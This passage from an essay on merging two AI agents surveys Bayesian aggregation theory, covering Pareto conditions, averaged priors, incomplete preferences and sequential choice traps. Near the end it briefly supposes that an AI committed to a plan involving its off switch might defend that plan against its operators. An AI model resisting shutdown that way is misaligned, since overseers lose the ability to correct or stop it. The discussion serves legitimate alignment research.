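A Bayesian successor would choose the arrangement worth 27 to each agent only to break a tie. As with a shared prior, letting the tint decide can never be worth more to the successor than giving the whole cake to one of the agents. A short menu of options can therefore make the Pareto condition easier to satisfy without making the successor any more willing to choose what suits both agents.

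A successor with one prior and one utility function can meet a set of Pareto-like requirements when each individual faces a separate uncertainty, independent of everyone else's. Billot and Vergopoulos (2016) find this in *Aggregation of Paretian preferences for independent individual uncertainties*, where the successor's prior is the product of the individual priors. For example, Alice's share might depend on the weather in one city and Bob's on the weather in another. If each has a forecast only for their own city, the successor can adopt both forecasts. It cannot do this with the safe, because both AIs have an opinion about the same lock.

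### When beliefs and values blur

All of these proofs assume that the successor's utility function is *state-independent*, which means that the successor values an outcome the same in every state. This isn't always reasonable even for one person. The standard counterexample is that most people would value a sum of money differently in states where they live than in states where they die.

The impossibility disappears if the successor's utilities may depend on the state. A successor that gives red a probability of 50 per cent can value Alice's cake at 27 and Bob's at 3 when the tint is red, and swap those values when it is green. Its expected utility for each act in the earlier table then equals the equal-weight sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Mongin proves that such a successor exists for any set of agents and satisfies every version of the Pareto condition.

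He is not impressed by this solution because the successor's choices no longer reveal what it believes. The two successors in the next table make the same choices, although one gives red a probability of 50 per cent and the other 75 per cent.

| Successor's probability of red | Alice's cake if red | Bob's cake if red | Alice's cake if green | Bob's cake if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
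| 75% | 18 | 2 | 6 | 54 |

Each value in the second row is smaller where red makes it more likely to count and larger where green makes it less likely, so the product of probability and utility stays the same. Choices depend only on this product. Mongin thinks that Bayesianism disappears along with the paradox, because it is no longer clear which probabilities the successor has.

To recover the probabilities, Mongin uses a method that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983. We ask each agent how it would rank acts if its probabilities were some given set, such as 50 per cent for each tint. From the answers we can infer how much it values each outcome in each state, and from its actual choices we can then infer its prior. Mongin requires the successor to respect the agents' shared answers to this hypothetical question as well as their shared preferences. The successor with a 50 per cent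 prior does not meet this requirement. If Alice and Bob both put red at 50 per cent, they would be indifferent between giving the cake to Alice if the tint is red and Bob if it is green, and doing the reverse, but the successor values the first arrangement at 27 and the second at 3.

Mongin shows that the impossibility then applies to each state separately. With two agents, the successor must, in every state, either share one agent's probability for that state or have the same utilities there as both of them. Some compromise is therefore possible in states where the agents have the same utilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) similarly find in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that a Bayesian compromise between two agents exists only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities can depend on the state and can be identified.

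For a merger, however, the hypothetical question seems irrelevant. Alice and Bob care about what the successor will do, judged by their own priors. They have no obvious reason to care how it would rank acts under probabilities that neither accepts. Mongin himself notes that an agent might see no sense in stating preferences based on a prior that isn't its own. So a successor with state-dependent utilities is a real option for Alice and Bob, although describing it as having a single set of beliefs is misleading.

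This also makes Dai's "irrational" successor look less alarming. Suppose the successor ranks acts by a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated from that agent's own beliefs. It can compare any two acts, its preferences never cycle, and it treats lotteries in the standard way. It breaks only one of Anscombe and Aumann's requirements, state-independence, because it prefers to give the cake to Alice if the tint is red and to Bob if it is green. The theorem doesn't rule out building this successor, only describing it with one prior and one state-independent utility function.

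### Which requirement should give way?

Mongin would rather keep the single prior and utility function and weaken the Pareto condition, though he calls this preference highly qualified. The Pareto condition is attractive because we think people should have the final say about their own values. But a preference between acts also depends on beliefs about facts, and Mongin argues that nobody has the final say about facts, because evidence can show a belief to be wrong. His example is an insurer who consults a panel of experts before launching a new policy. If the experts all favour the policy only because their mistakes happen to lead them to the same choice, the insurer shouldn't feel bound by their agreement. An insurer who can find out the experts' probabilities and utilities should combine the probabilities separately from the utilities, and respect unanimity only about outcomes.

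He admits that facts and values can't be cleanly separated. People consider a hole in the ozone layer bad partly because of what they believe about its effects, and a fortune is worth less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow. Gilboa and colleagues also weaken the condition and obtain a successor whose beliefs and utilities are both linear combinations of the individuals'.

The insurer only needs the experts' advice, though, and can overrule them if their reasons conflict, whereas Alice and Bob must both consent to the successor. Alice will judge it by her own prior even if Bob thinks that prior is mistaken. A weaker Pareto condition therefore helps them only if both would still accept a successor that sometimes goes against a preference they share.

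## When would both agents accept a compromise prior?

Economists who want a group to have a single prior usually weaken the Pareto condition, so that the group may go against some preferences its members share. They justify this by pointing to spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice for contradictory reasons, so at least one of them must be wrong about something relevant to the choice. For example, Alice and Bob both wanted to try the safe, but only because each was sure of a different combination.

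Gilboa and colleagues use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each therefore wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 83 per cent. Both are at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so both prefer the duel. The ordinary Pareto condition would require society to prefer it too, even though one of them will die and their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

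The paper argues only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. In a similar example it cites from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, every expert on a panel prefers option A to option B, but B has the higher expected utility if one averages their utilities and their probabilities. Raiffa thought it was right to go by the averages.

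### Agreement about the odds

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto condition only for lotteries, their term for options whose possible results have probabilities that everyone accepts. If all the individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They prove that a Bayesian society meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions and its prior is a linear combination of their priors. This is the successor that Dai first proposed.

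The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The part about priors is more surprising, because the condition only covers options whose odds nobody disputes. Like Mongin's version of the impossibility theorem, the proof assumes that events can be divided as finely as one likes. It starts with an event that Alice and Bob both consider 50 per cent likely. Both are indifferent between a bet that gives outcome x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and a bet that gives the reverse. The successor must be indifferent too, even if it prefers x to y, and that is only possible if it also considers the event 50 per cent likely.

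Suppose Alice and Bob each think that two events, E and F, are equally likely, though they may disagree about how likely. Suppose also that the successor thinks E is more likely than F. We can then construct a third event whose probability, for all three agents, is halfway between the probability that E happens and the probability that F doesn't. That probability is exactly 50 per cent for Alice and Bob but higher for the successor, which the first step rules out. So the successor's probability for an event can depend only on the probabilities that Alice and Bob give it. A similar argument shows that the dependence is linear.

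The theorem requires the credence weights to sum to 1, but they don't have to be positive. If Alice puts red at 90 per cent and Bob puts it at 10 per cent, a successor with a credence weight of 1.1 on Alice's prior and −0.1 on Bob's would put red at 98 per cent, which is further from Bob's credence than Alice's is. The theorem also allows a successor that adopts Alice's prior or one that ignores Bob's goals. Excluding these cases takes stronger conditions, which Gilboa and colleagues borrow from Harsanyi and Mongin. The theorem doesn't link the credence weights to the weights on goals, so a successor could give most of the weight on beliefs to Alice and most of the weight on goals to Bob.

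Harsanyi's theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated, and Nascimento shows that the same is true for beliefs. If a successor only approximately meets conditions like Harsanyi's, its prior is still approximately a linear combination of the individuals' priors.

The averaged successor in the safe example passes the restricted test. Alice and Bob disagree about how likely each combination is to work, so trying both is not a lottery in the required sense, and their shared wish to do it doesn't count. To see what the successor counts instead, write v for the credence weight on Alice's prior and w for the weight on her utility function. Its value for any option is then

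w × v × (Alice's utility, expected by Alice)
\+ w × (1 − v) × (Alice's utility, expected by Bob)
\+ (1 − w) × v × (Bob's utility, expected by Alice)
\+ (1 − w) × (1 − v) × (Bob's utility, expected by Bob).

Alice judges an option only by the first of these four expectations, and Bob judges it only by the last. The middle two measure how well each agent would do if the other agent's beliefs were correct. If the successor tries both combinations, the four expectations are 2.7, 0, 0 and 2.7. If it tries neither, they are all 2. With equal weights, trying both is worth 1.35 and trying neither is worth 2, so the two expectations that neither agent considers determine the choice.

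### Bets and other deals

The restricted condition does not cover many agreements, because people rarely give every relevant event the same probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a more selective test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Under this test, one option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if some single belief, which none of them has to hold, would make them all prefer it.

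They compare two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. Ann and Bill agree that she will get both dollars if it does and he will get both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with $1.33, but they couldn't both expect a gain if they agreed on the probability.

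In the second deal, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance, but he would supply the million in return for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree even more than Ann and Bill, but both would still want the deal if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

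In the safe example, this test removes the objection to the averaged successor. No single belief would make both AIs want both attempts, since it would have to give two rival combinations a two-thirds chance each. A theorem by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler gives the same result without using probabilities. It shows that a single belief can make every agent prefer the proposed option only if, for every weighting of the agents, that option gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. With equal weights, the two attempts fail this condition because they produce at most 3 utils in total, while keeping both dollars produces 4 whatever the correct combination is.

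However, the answer depends on which states we include. Suppose we add a state in which the lock is broken, any combination opens it, and it holds a full prize for each AI. Alice and Bob both consider this impossible. But if both were certain of it, each would want to try the lock, so a single belief now supports both attempts and their agreement counts again. The paper acknowledges this weakness. It could avoid the problem by allowing only beliefs that lie between the agents' own, as Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong do in a related proposal. It rejects this restriction because if some of the agents must be wrong, all of them might be, even about things they agree on.

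This defence of the averaged prior has a more serious problem. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot can accept a side deal that gives Bob 1 util for certain, and gives Alice 1 util if the tint is red but takes 5 from her if it is green. Alice thinks red is 90 per cent likely, so she expects to gain 0.4. Both would still want the deal if Bob shared her belief, so it passes the no-betting test. But a successor that thinks red is 50 per cent likely expects Alice to lose 2. If it weights the two utility functions equally, it turns the deal down, because Alice's expected loss outweighs Bob's gain.

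So an averaged successor can go against agreements that have nothing to do with betting. It is sure to respect an agreement only if each agent would prefer it under both agents' beliefs, because then all four expectations in the formula favour it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler mention this stricter test as an alternative and credit it to Gayer. The side deal fails the test because Alice would lose 4.4 under Bob's beliefs.

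Some theorists reject the idea of spurious unanimity. The oil bet is mathematically the same as a swap of fruit between Alice, who prefers apples, and Bob, who prefers bananas. If probabilities are only a device for describing an agent's choices, there is no reason to approve of the swap and disapprove of the bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find this view coherent but unhelpful, because people argue about what probabilities should be but not about which fruit to prefer. We don't need to settle this question to merge the agents, because Alice makes the same choices on either view.

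### Later axioms

Dietrich has two objections to the restricted condition. The first is that agreement about the odds can itself be spurious. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), he imagines that everybody in Britain thinks leaving the European Union would damage the economy. Some think so because they believe the government's advisers predicted damage and are truthful, others because they believe the advisers denied it and are mistaken. Everyone assigns the same probability to damage, so the restricted condition applies, but their reasons contradict each other, as the duellists' did. Dietrich therefore applies the Pareto condition only when the individuals agree on the probability of every event.

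His second complaint is about learning. He changes the duel so that the second gentleman might have a better weapon, and then both men learn that the second gentleman doesn't have one. If the group averages the men's updated beliefs, it gives the first gentleman a 72 per cent chance of winning. If it averages their original beliefs and then updates by Bayes' rule, it gives him an 83 per cent chance. Dietrich requires the two procedures to agree. He also requires small changes in the individuals' preferences to have small effects on the group's.

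Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states and the individuals' values stay fixed, only one kind of rule meets all his requirements. It combines the utilities linearly and the priors geometrically. To combine the priors, it raises each individual's probability for a state to the power of that individual's credence weight, multiplies the results, and rescales these products so that they sum to 1 across the states. In the safe example, linear averaging gives each AI's combination a 45 per cent chance, while geometric averaging gives both combinations no chance, because each AI rules out the other's. Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule could also satisfy the older restricted condition unless one individual's prior received all the credence weight.

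A successor that starts with a linear average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs can still update by Bayes' rule from then on. Dietrich's requirement adds that Alice and Bob would get the same successor whether they merged before or after receiving shared news, so neither could gain by waiting for the news.

Private information causes a related problem, which Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance. Suppose Alice has learned that horse 1 will lose a three-horse race, and Bob has learned that horse 2 will lose. Each gives the remaining two horses even chances. Both are then indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet against it, but their combined information implies that horse 3 will win. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) concludes that the restricted condition may be too strong when agents have different private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024)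 points out that a planner who knows the individuals' beliefs well enough to apply the condition also knows what each has ruled out, and could pool that information first. Merging AIs would pool their information anyway if they handed over everything they knew, as Dai proposed.

Other proposals differ in which beliefs they allow the group to consider. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count unanimity only under beliefs that society can regard as reasonable. They again find that society must combine utilities and beliefs separately, this time with nonnegative weights. Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, starts from a set of reasonable beliefs and derives a planner who judges each option by whichever of those beliefs makes it look worst.

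If each agent considers a range of priors plausible, the group may need a range as well. Danan and colleagues (2016) apply the Pareto condition only where the individuals' tastes don't conflict, and find that every prior in the group's range must be a weighted average of priors that the individuals hold. Kurata and Nakamura add that, when tastes agree, the group shouldn't be confident that one option is at least as good as another if no individual is. As a result, for any choice of one prior from each individual, the group's range must include a weighted average of those priors. Suppose two politicians want the same things from a reform, and one puts its chance of success at 60 to 80 per cent while the other puts it at 20 to 30 per cent. Danan and colleagues' condition would let the group settle on exactly 80 per cent. Kurata and Nakamura's would require the group's range to include at least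 one figure between 30 and 60 per cent.

The proviso about tastes is also needed when beliefs are imprecise. Suppose two politicians with opposite goals both think the chance of some event is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. A reform gives the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second politician the reverse. Neither is confident that the status quo, worth 0 to both, is at least as good as the reform, because each can point to an 80 per cent chance of the outcome they like. But the reform produces a total of −40 either way, so their unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are identical. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies the same kind of requirement when the odds are known. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that their no-betting test may be too narrow for agents who aren't Bayesian.

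None of these refinements would lead the successor to try both combinations. If it adds the two AIs' utilities with equal weights, trying both gives a lower total than trying neither in every possible state, regardless of how it averages the priors, how cautious it is or how many priors it considers.

### The agents can refuse

All this work advises planners who, like Mongin's insurer, can overrule the people they consult. For example, a country must have one policy on nuclear power even if its citizens disagree about the risks. When Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare their test with the earlier theorem, they say that the averaged preferences the theorem produces are "not very relevant for decentralized decisions".

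Until both agents have signed, each decides for itself whether to merge. Alice expects 2.7 utils from staying separate and 2 from the averaged successor. An economist might tell her that her agreement with Bob is spurious because it rests on conflicting beliefs. She can accept that one of them must be wrong and reply that it is Bob, and Bob can say the same about her. Weakening the Pareto condition changes which successors count as fair or sensible, but not what either agent expects from refusing to merge.

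The argument for overruling people is strongest when they decide for somebody else. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think regulators have a particularly good case for restricting bets by institutions that manage other people's money. It would be troubling if a pension fund offered its members half the market return because it had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs on their behalf. An AI that negotiated a merger for its users would be in much the same position, and the users might not want it to hold out for its own prior. That would give the users a reason to overrule their AI, but the AI on the other side of the deal would still have no power to do so.

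One reply is that Alice should be less confident, because Bob's disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision maker whose experts all value an option at 100 but have very different beliefs about it. The decision maker may doubt that figure because of the disagreement and choose a less risky option. If Alice reasoned this way, she would need to give Bob's prior only about 26 per cent of the weight before her probability that her combination is right fell below two thirds, and she would then rather keep her dollar. If Bob did the same, neither would try the safe even without a merger, and neither would object to a successor that left it alone.

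Whether Alice should accept a compromise prior depends on where she thinks the disagreement came from. If she thinks both priors are accidents of design, she has little reason to trust hers over Bob's. But she might have a specific reason to think Bob's designers made an error. Brandl notes that an agent may keep its belief even after learning the other's if their disagreement doesn't come from different information. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler ask whether their agents should trust their own probabilities at all, and answer "Perhaps so" to the suggestion that the agents should think harder about it.

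The difficulty with this reply is that Alice and Bob have already compared their beliefs and taken into account everything they consider relevant. The priors in the example already reflect any influence Bob's disagreement had on Alice. The reply gives a reason to expect careful agents to disagree less, and so to lose less from a compromise prior, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to accept a compromise over whatever disagreement remains.

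### When refusing is expensive

Alice can accept a successor whose beliefs she thinks are wrong if it benefits her enough in other ways. In the cake example, Alice thinks the tint is 90 per cent likely to be red, Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely, and each expects a scramble for the cake to be worth 12. A successor that averages their priors and weights their utilities equally will cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Both would prefer it to give the cake to Alice if the tint is red and to Bob if it is green, since each expects 27 from that. With the compromise prior, each expects 7 less than under that arrangement but 8 more than from the scramble, so both have reason to accept it.

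The safe example led to a refusal because the AIs lost nothing by staying separate. Suppose instead that each AI loses some utils guarding against the other for as long as they remain separate. The next table compares three possible successors, still assuming that each AI counts only its own dollar and winnings.

| Cost of staying separate, for each AI | Fallback | Averaged prior (worth 2 to each) | One AI's prior, chosen by coin toss (worth 2.35 to each) | Tries both combinations (worth 2.7 to each) |
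|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | Both refuse | Both refuse | Neither gains or loses |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | Both refuse | Both accept | Both accept |
| 1 | 1.7 | Both accept | Both accept | Both accept |

Both AIs would accept the averaged successor once conflict reduces each one's utility by more than 0.7 utils. In a real merger, the comparison would cover everything the successor might ever do. The decision would be easy for two AIs that disagreed about a few minor matters and were using half their resources for defence, but it might not be easy for two that disagreed about which technologies would work and cared mainly about the results.

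The successor with the averaged prior is the worst of the three for both AIs, whatever the cost of conflict. Even a coin toss is better, because the resulting successor makes one attempt that the winner considers worthwhile, while the averaged successor makes none. Alice and Bob might accept the averaged successor if it were the only alternative to conflict, but they have no reason to choose it if they can build something else.

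The agents may also be able to end the conflict without merging. If monitoring a truce reduced each agent's payoff by 0.3 utils, each would expect 2.4 utils from staying separate under the truce. That is more than either expects from the averaged prior or the coin toss, so only the successor in the table that tries both combinations could still give them a reason to merge.

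## Could the successor leave some choices undecided?

Alice and Bob would not need a compromise prior if their successor had no view where they disagree. This *unanimity successor* ranks one option at least as high as another only if Alice and Bob both do, each judging by their own prior and utility function. If at least one of them also strictly prefers that option, so does the successor. It leaves every other pair of options unranked.

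We can write each option as a pair of numbers, Alice's expected utility and then Bob's. If Alice thinks the tint is 90 per cent likely to be red and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely, splitting the cake gives (20, 20), and giving it all to Alice on red and all to Bob on green gives (27, 27). Both prefer the second option, so the successor does too. A third option, giving Alice the whole cake on red and splitting it on green, gives (29, 18). Alice likes this better than (27, 27) and Bob likes it less, so the successor doesn't rank the two.

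Preferences with gaps like this are *incomplete*. A gap differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option doesn't close it. If both numbers in (29, 18) rose by half a util, Bob would still object to giving up (27, 27) for the improved option. An indifferent successor would take it.

The unanimity successor satisfies the Pareto condition by construction, and it also handles Dai's safe example. If each AI counts only its own dollar and winnings, neither prefers any other choice to trying both combinations. The successor therefore tries both, even though the two AIs have contradictory reasons for doing so.

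### Two outlooks with nothing in between

If Alice and Bob had the same prior, this successor could be accurately described as an ordinary Bayesian agent that hasn't decided how to weigh Alice against Bob. Such an agent would consult a range of compromise agents, each with some blend of the two priors and the two utility functions, and would act whenever they all agreed. With a shared prior, every weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities would respect every preference they share, so consulting the compromise agents as well as Alice and Bob would change nothing.

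When Alice and Bob differ in both priors and goals, a successor that also consults compromise agents loses preferences they both hold. The agent halfway between them values the even split at 20 and the deal that depends on the tint at 15. If the successor needed that agent's consent too, it would no longer prefer the tint deal (27, 27) to the even split (20, 20). Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that the only Bayesian agents that respect all the shared preferences are the two originals, so the successor can consult only Alice's outlook and Bob's.

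A successor that leaves some choices undecided can lie between the two outlooks, but it isn't a Bayesian agent. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops Anscombe and Aumann's completeness axiom, which requires the agent to rank every pair of options. He finds that the remaining axioms describe an agent with a set of expected utilities, which contains every average of its members. The utilities may depend on the state, though at least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of a prior and a utility function. For Alice and Bob, the ordinary pairs are the two ends of the set, and everything between them is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, added axioms that limit how far the utilities can depend on the state, and obtained a set of prior and utility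 pairs in which the utilities are almost the same in every state.

The successor's preferences depend on keeping each prior paired with its own utility function. If it instead allowed any combination of the two priors and two utility functions, it would also consider how well Alice does if Bob's beliefs are right, and how well Bob does if Alice's are. By those standards, letting the tint decide is worth only 3 and the even split is worth 20, so the successor would no longer prefer (27, 27) to (20, 20). It would also be undecided about the safe. Nau thinks that separate sets of priors and utilities lack a compelling basis in axioms, whereas one can read a set of pairs as a group of Bayesian agents.

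Blending the utilities and leaving only the beliefs open is no better. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) considers a group that has one utility function and a range of priors, and that prefers one option to another only if it does better under every prior in the range. The paper proves that if the individuals have precise priors and sufficiently different tastes, such a group can respect all their shared preferences only by becoming an ordinary Bayesian agent, and therefore a copy of one of them. The cake example shows why a wider range of priors doesn't help. With equal weights on the two utility functions, letting the tint decide is worth 15 under every prior, and the even split is worth 20. The group therefore prefers the even split, even though both Alice and Bob would rather let the tint decide.

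The same problem affects a criterion that Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed for planners who suspect that biases have distorted people's beliefs. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains, their planner ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs, which leaves many policies unranked. Their criterion is a special case of Danan and colleagues' framework. It is neutral between Alice's beliefs and Bob's, but if the planner gives their utilities equal weight, it still ranks the even split above (27, 27).

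### What does it do when it has no preference?

A successor has to act even when its preferences don't determine which option to choose. It could stick to a default and switch only to an option that it prefers. This protects both agents from losing anything they already have, but it makes the result depend on the order in which options are offered. Suppose the default is a scramble for the cake, worth (12, 12) to Alice and Bob. If the successor is offered (27, 27) first, it accepts and later turns down (29, 18). If it is offered (29, 18) first, it accepts that and later turns down (27, 27). Anyone who controls the order of the offers can therefore decide which of these outcomes Alice and Bob get.

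The successor could instead pick any *undominated* option, meaning that it prefers no other available option to that one. This leaves it a lot of freedom. For example, giving Alice the whole cake, worth 30 to her and 0 to Bob, is undominated because any change would give her less. Bob expects 12 from a scramble, so he would not agree to build a successor that might do this. Alice and Bob could require that the successor never choose an option worth less than 12 to either of them.

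Even then, picking arbitrarily can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the successor has three options left: (27, 27), (29, 18) and its mirror image (18, 29), in which the robot splits the cake on red and gives it to Bob on green. No option is better than another for both Alice and Bob. But if the successor is equally likely to pick each one, they both expect about 24.7, so they would both rather have (27, 27) for certain.

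A stricter rule allows only options that are best under at least one outlook. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it in *Hard Choices* (1986), a book about agents who must act before resolving a conflict among their values. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for the rule in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, where the set of outlooks is fixed and each outlook pairs a prior with a utility function.

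This rule suits a merger badly because it excludes a good compromise. Of the three options above, (29, 18) is best on Alice's outlook and (18, 29) is best on Bob's, so the successor can never choose (27, 27), although it is a close second for both of them. If the successor tosses a coin between the other two, Alice and Bob each expect only 23.5. Without the condition about the scramble, the successor would always give the whole cake to one of them.

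Economists have less reason to worry about this, because they usually start from a single utility function and a range of priors without gaps. Danan and colleagues show that if such a group can also mix its options, every undominated option is best under at least one prior in the range. The unanimity successor has only two outlooks, so an option can be undominated without being best under either. Levi requires an agent's set of probabilities to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For Alice and Bob, this would bring back the averaged priors that caused the problem.

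Danan and colleagues also examine how a group could settle the choices it leaves undecided. In their climate example, the French and British governments' ranges for the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy overlap between 40 and 50 per cent, so the European Commission uses that range. Suppose a sea wall is worth 100 if the warming happens and nothing if it doesn't, while the same money is worth 46 elsewhere. The wall's expected value is between 40 and 50, so the Commission has no clear preference. If it is as cautious as possible, it will value the wall at 40 and spend the money elsewhere, but if it is as optimistic as possible, it will value the wall at 50 and build it. Danan and colleagues prove that almost any consistent way of settling undecided choices amounts to choosing a degree of caution like this, possibly a different degree for each option.

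Caution doesn't help Alice and Bob in the same way, because they have no common scale on which to find the worst case. A successor that chose the pair with the highest lower number would choose (27, 27). But if Alice multiplied all her utilities by ten, which wouldn't change her preferences, the three pairs would become (270, 27), (290, 18) and (180, 29), and the successor would choose the last. Alice and Bob would first have to agree how her utilities compare with his, which would settle most of what the successor was supposed to leave open.

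### The swapping trap

A successor that may pick any undominated option can also go wrong when it makes several choices in sequence. Suppose it is committed to (29, 18) and can swap this for (18, 29). Alice would lose and Bob would gain, so it has no preference, and it swaps. It is then offered the original arrangement back, except that Alice and Bob would each lose 1 util, leaving (28, 17). Now Alice would gain and Bob would lose, so it again has no preference, and it swaps. Both Alice and Bob are worse off at (28, 17) than they were at (29, 18).

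*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes traps where an agent's preferences force it into a sure loss from traps where they only allow one. The swapping trap is the second, milder kind, because the successor could have declined either swap without going against any preference. But an agent that avoids losses only when it happens to pick well is still a poor choice to control all your resources.

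To fix this, the successor should remember the options it has passed up and refuse any option that is worse than one of them. After swapping (29, 18) for (18, 29), it would turn down (28, 17), and Bob would keep his gain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a policy of this kind. He hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it.

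Petersen turns the repair into a rule for choosing plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and may pick any that none of the others beat at an earlier step. In the trap, swapping twice is worse than never swapping, so the agent rules it out at the start and keeps it ruled out after the first swap.

He proves that an agent following this rule never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain, as long as it knows what choices are coming or has probabilities for them. The result holds for an agent that replans at every step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It also holds, without that condition, for an agent that works backwards from its last choice and predicts what it will do at each point. An agent that fixes a plan at the start and sticks to it is safe almost by definition.

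However, Petersen's proofs assume precise beliefs, and the unanimity successor has two priors. Suppose it doesn't consider the cake until the camera has shown the tint. No uncertainty is left by then, so giving Bob the whole cake is undominated if the tint is red, and giving it to Alice is undominated if the tint is green. But because Alice expects red and Bob expects green, a successor that would do both is worth only (3, 3) in advance, which is worse for both of them than the scramble.

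The successor can avoid this by choosing a complete plan, with an action for each tint, before it looks, and then keeping to it. If the plan is undominated in advance, the part that remains after any observation is undominated too. Otherwise the successor could replace that part with something better for both agents, which would have made the whole plan better for both from the start. So the basic idea of the repair works with two priors, but the successor has to remember what it would have done if the evidence had been different, as well as the offers it has turned down.

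### Would the two sides rather settle it?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps in preferences don't last, because the parties behind them gain by closing them. John Wentworth had argued almost the opposite four years earlier. In a post called *Why Subagents?*, he claimed that a system can be impossible to exploit without maximising any utility function, and that one can treat such a system as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function. His main example was a financial market. The AI researcher Nate Soares convinced him that he had forgotten about contracts. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* condenses earlier conversations on the subject, including part of a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

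In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza and are sometimes offered one with a different topping in exchange. They accept only if both prefer the new one. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni, if nobody offers them that exchange directly.

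They can do better if each gives up one veto. John lets mushroom change to anchovy, and David lets anchovy change to pepperoni. Giving up these vetoes entirely could leave one of them worse off if one kind of offer is much more common than the other, so they let each veto lapse only with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract's only effect is then that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, a change they both like.

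Wentworth and Lorell think this works whenever a system prefers B to A but ranks neither against some third option C. Preferences without this pattern correspond to a utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents will keep making contracts until they become a single utility maximiser. The unanimity successor in the cake example also has this pattern, since it prefers (27, 27) to (20, 20) but ranks neither against (29, 18).

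In a comment on his own post, Petersen replies that the argument depends on John and David looking only one step ahead and keeping the pizza they have unless both prefer another. A successor with these habits would avoid the swapping trap, but in the reverse case, starting from (28, 17), it would refuse to pass through (18, 29) to reach (29, 18), which is better for both agents. An agent that plans ahead by Petersen's rule would reach it. He concludes that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid dominated choices.

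Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, so the gaps in its preferences all close immediately. Petersen had anticipated this objection in his post with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. In his reply, Petersen added that an agent that picks one of two such options might pick the other if offered the same choice again.

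Unexpected options complicate Petersen's answer. If the successor gave up (29, 18) without knowing that (28, 17) would later turn up, its memory of that choice now forces it to keep (18, 29) rather than take (28, 17), although it has no preference between the two. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves a limit on it. However, the proof assumes that the options fall into separate classes, with every option comparable to all the others in its class and to none outside it. The unanimity successor's options don't fall into such classes, because it ranks the scramble, (12, 12), below both (27, 27) and (29, 18) but doesn't rank those two against each other. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't apply to it.

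This dispute matters a great deal to Thornley's project, because an AI that commits itself at the start to a plan involving its off switch might defend that plan against its operators. It matters less to Alice and Bob, who would be happy for their successor to pick a good plan and behave as though it had always preferred it. But they do care which plan it picks, because they expect 24.7 each if it chooses at random among the three acceptable options and 27 each if they tell it which one to choose. So even if Petersen is right that gaps don't make an agent exploitable, Alice and Bob have a reason to close this gap before they merge.

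### When the subagents disagree about the facts

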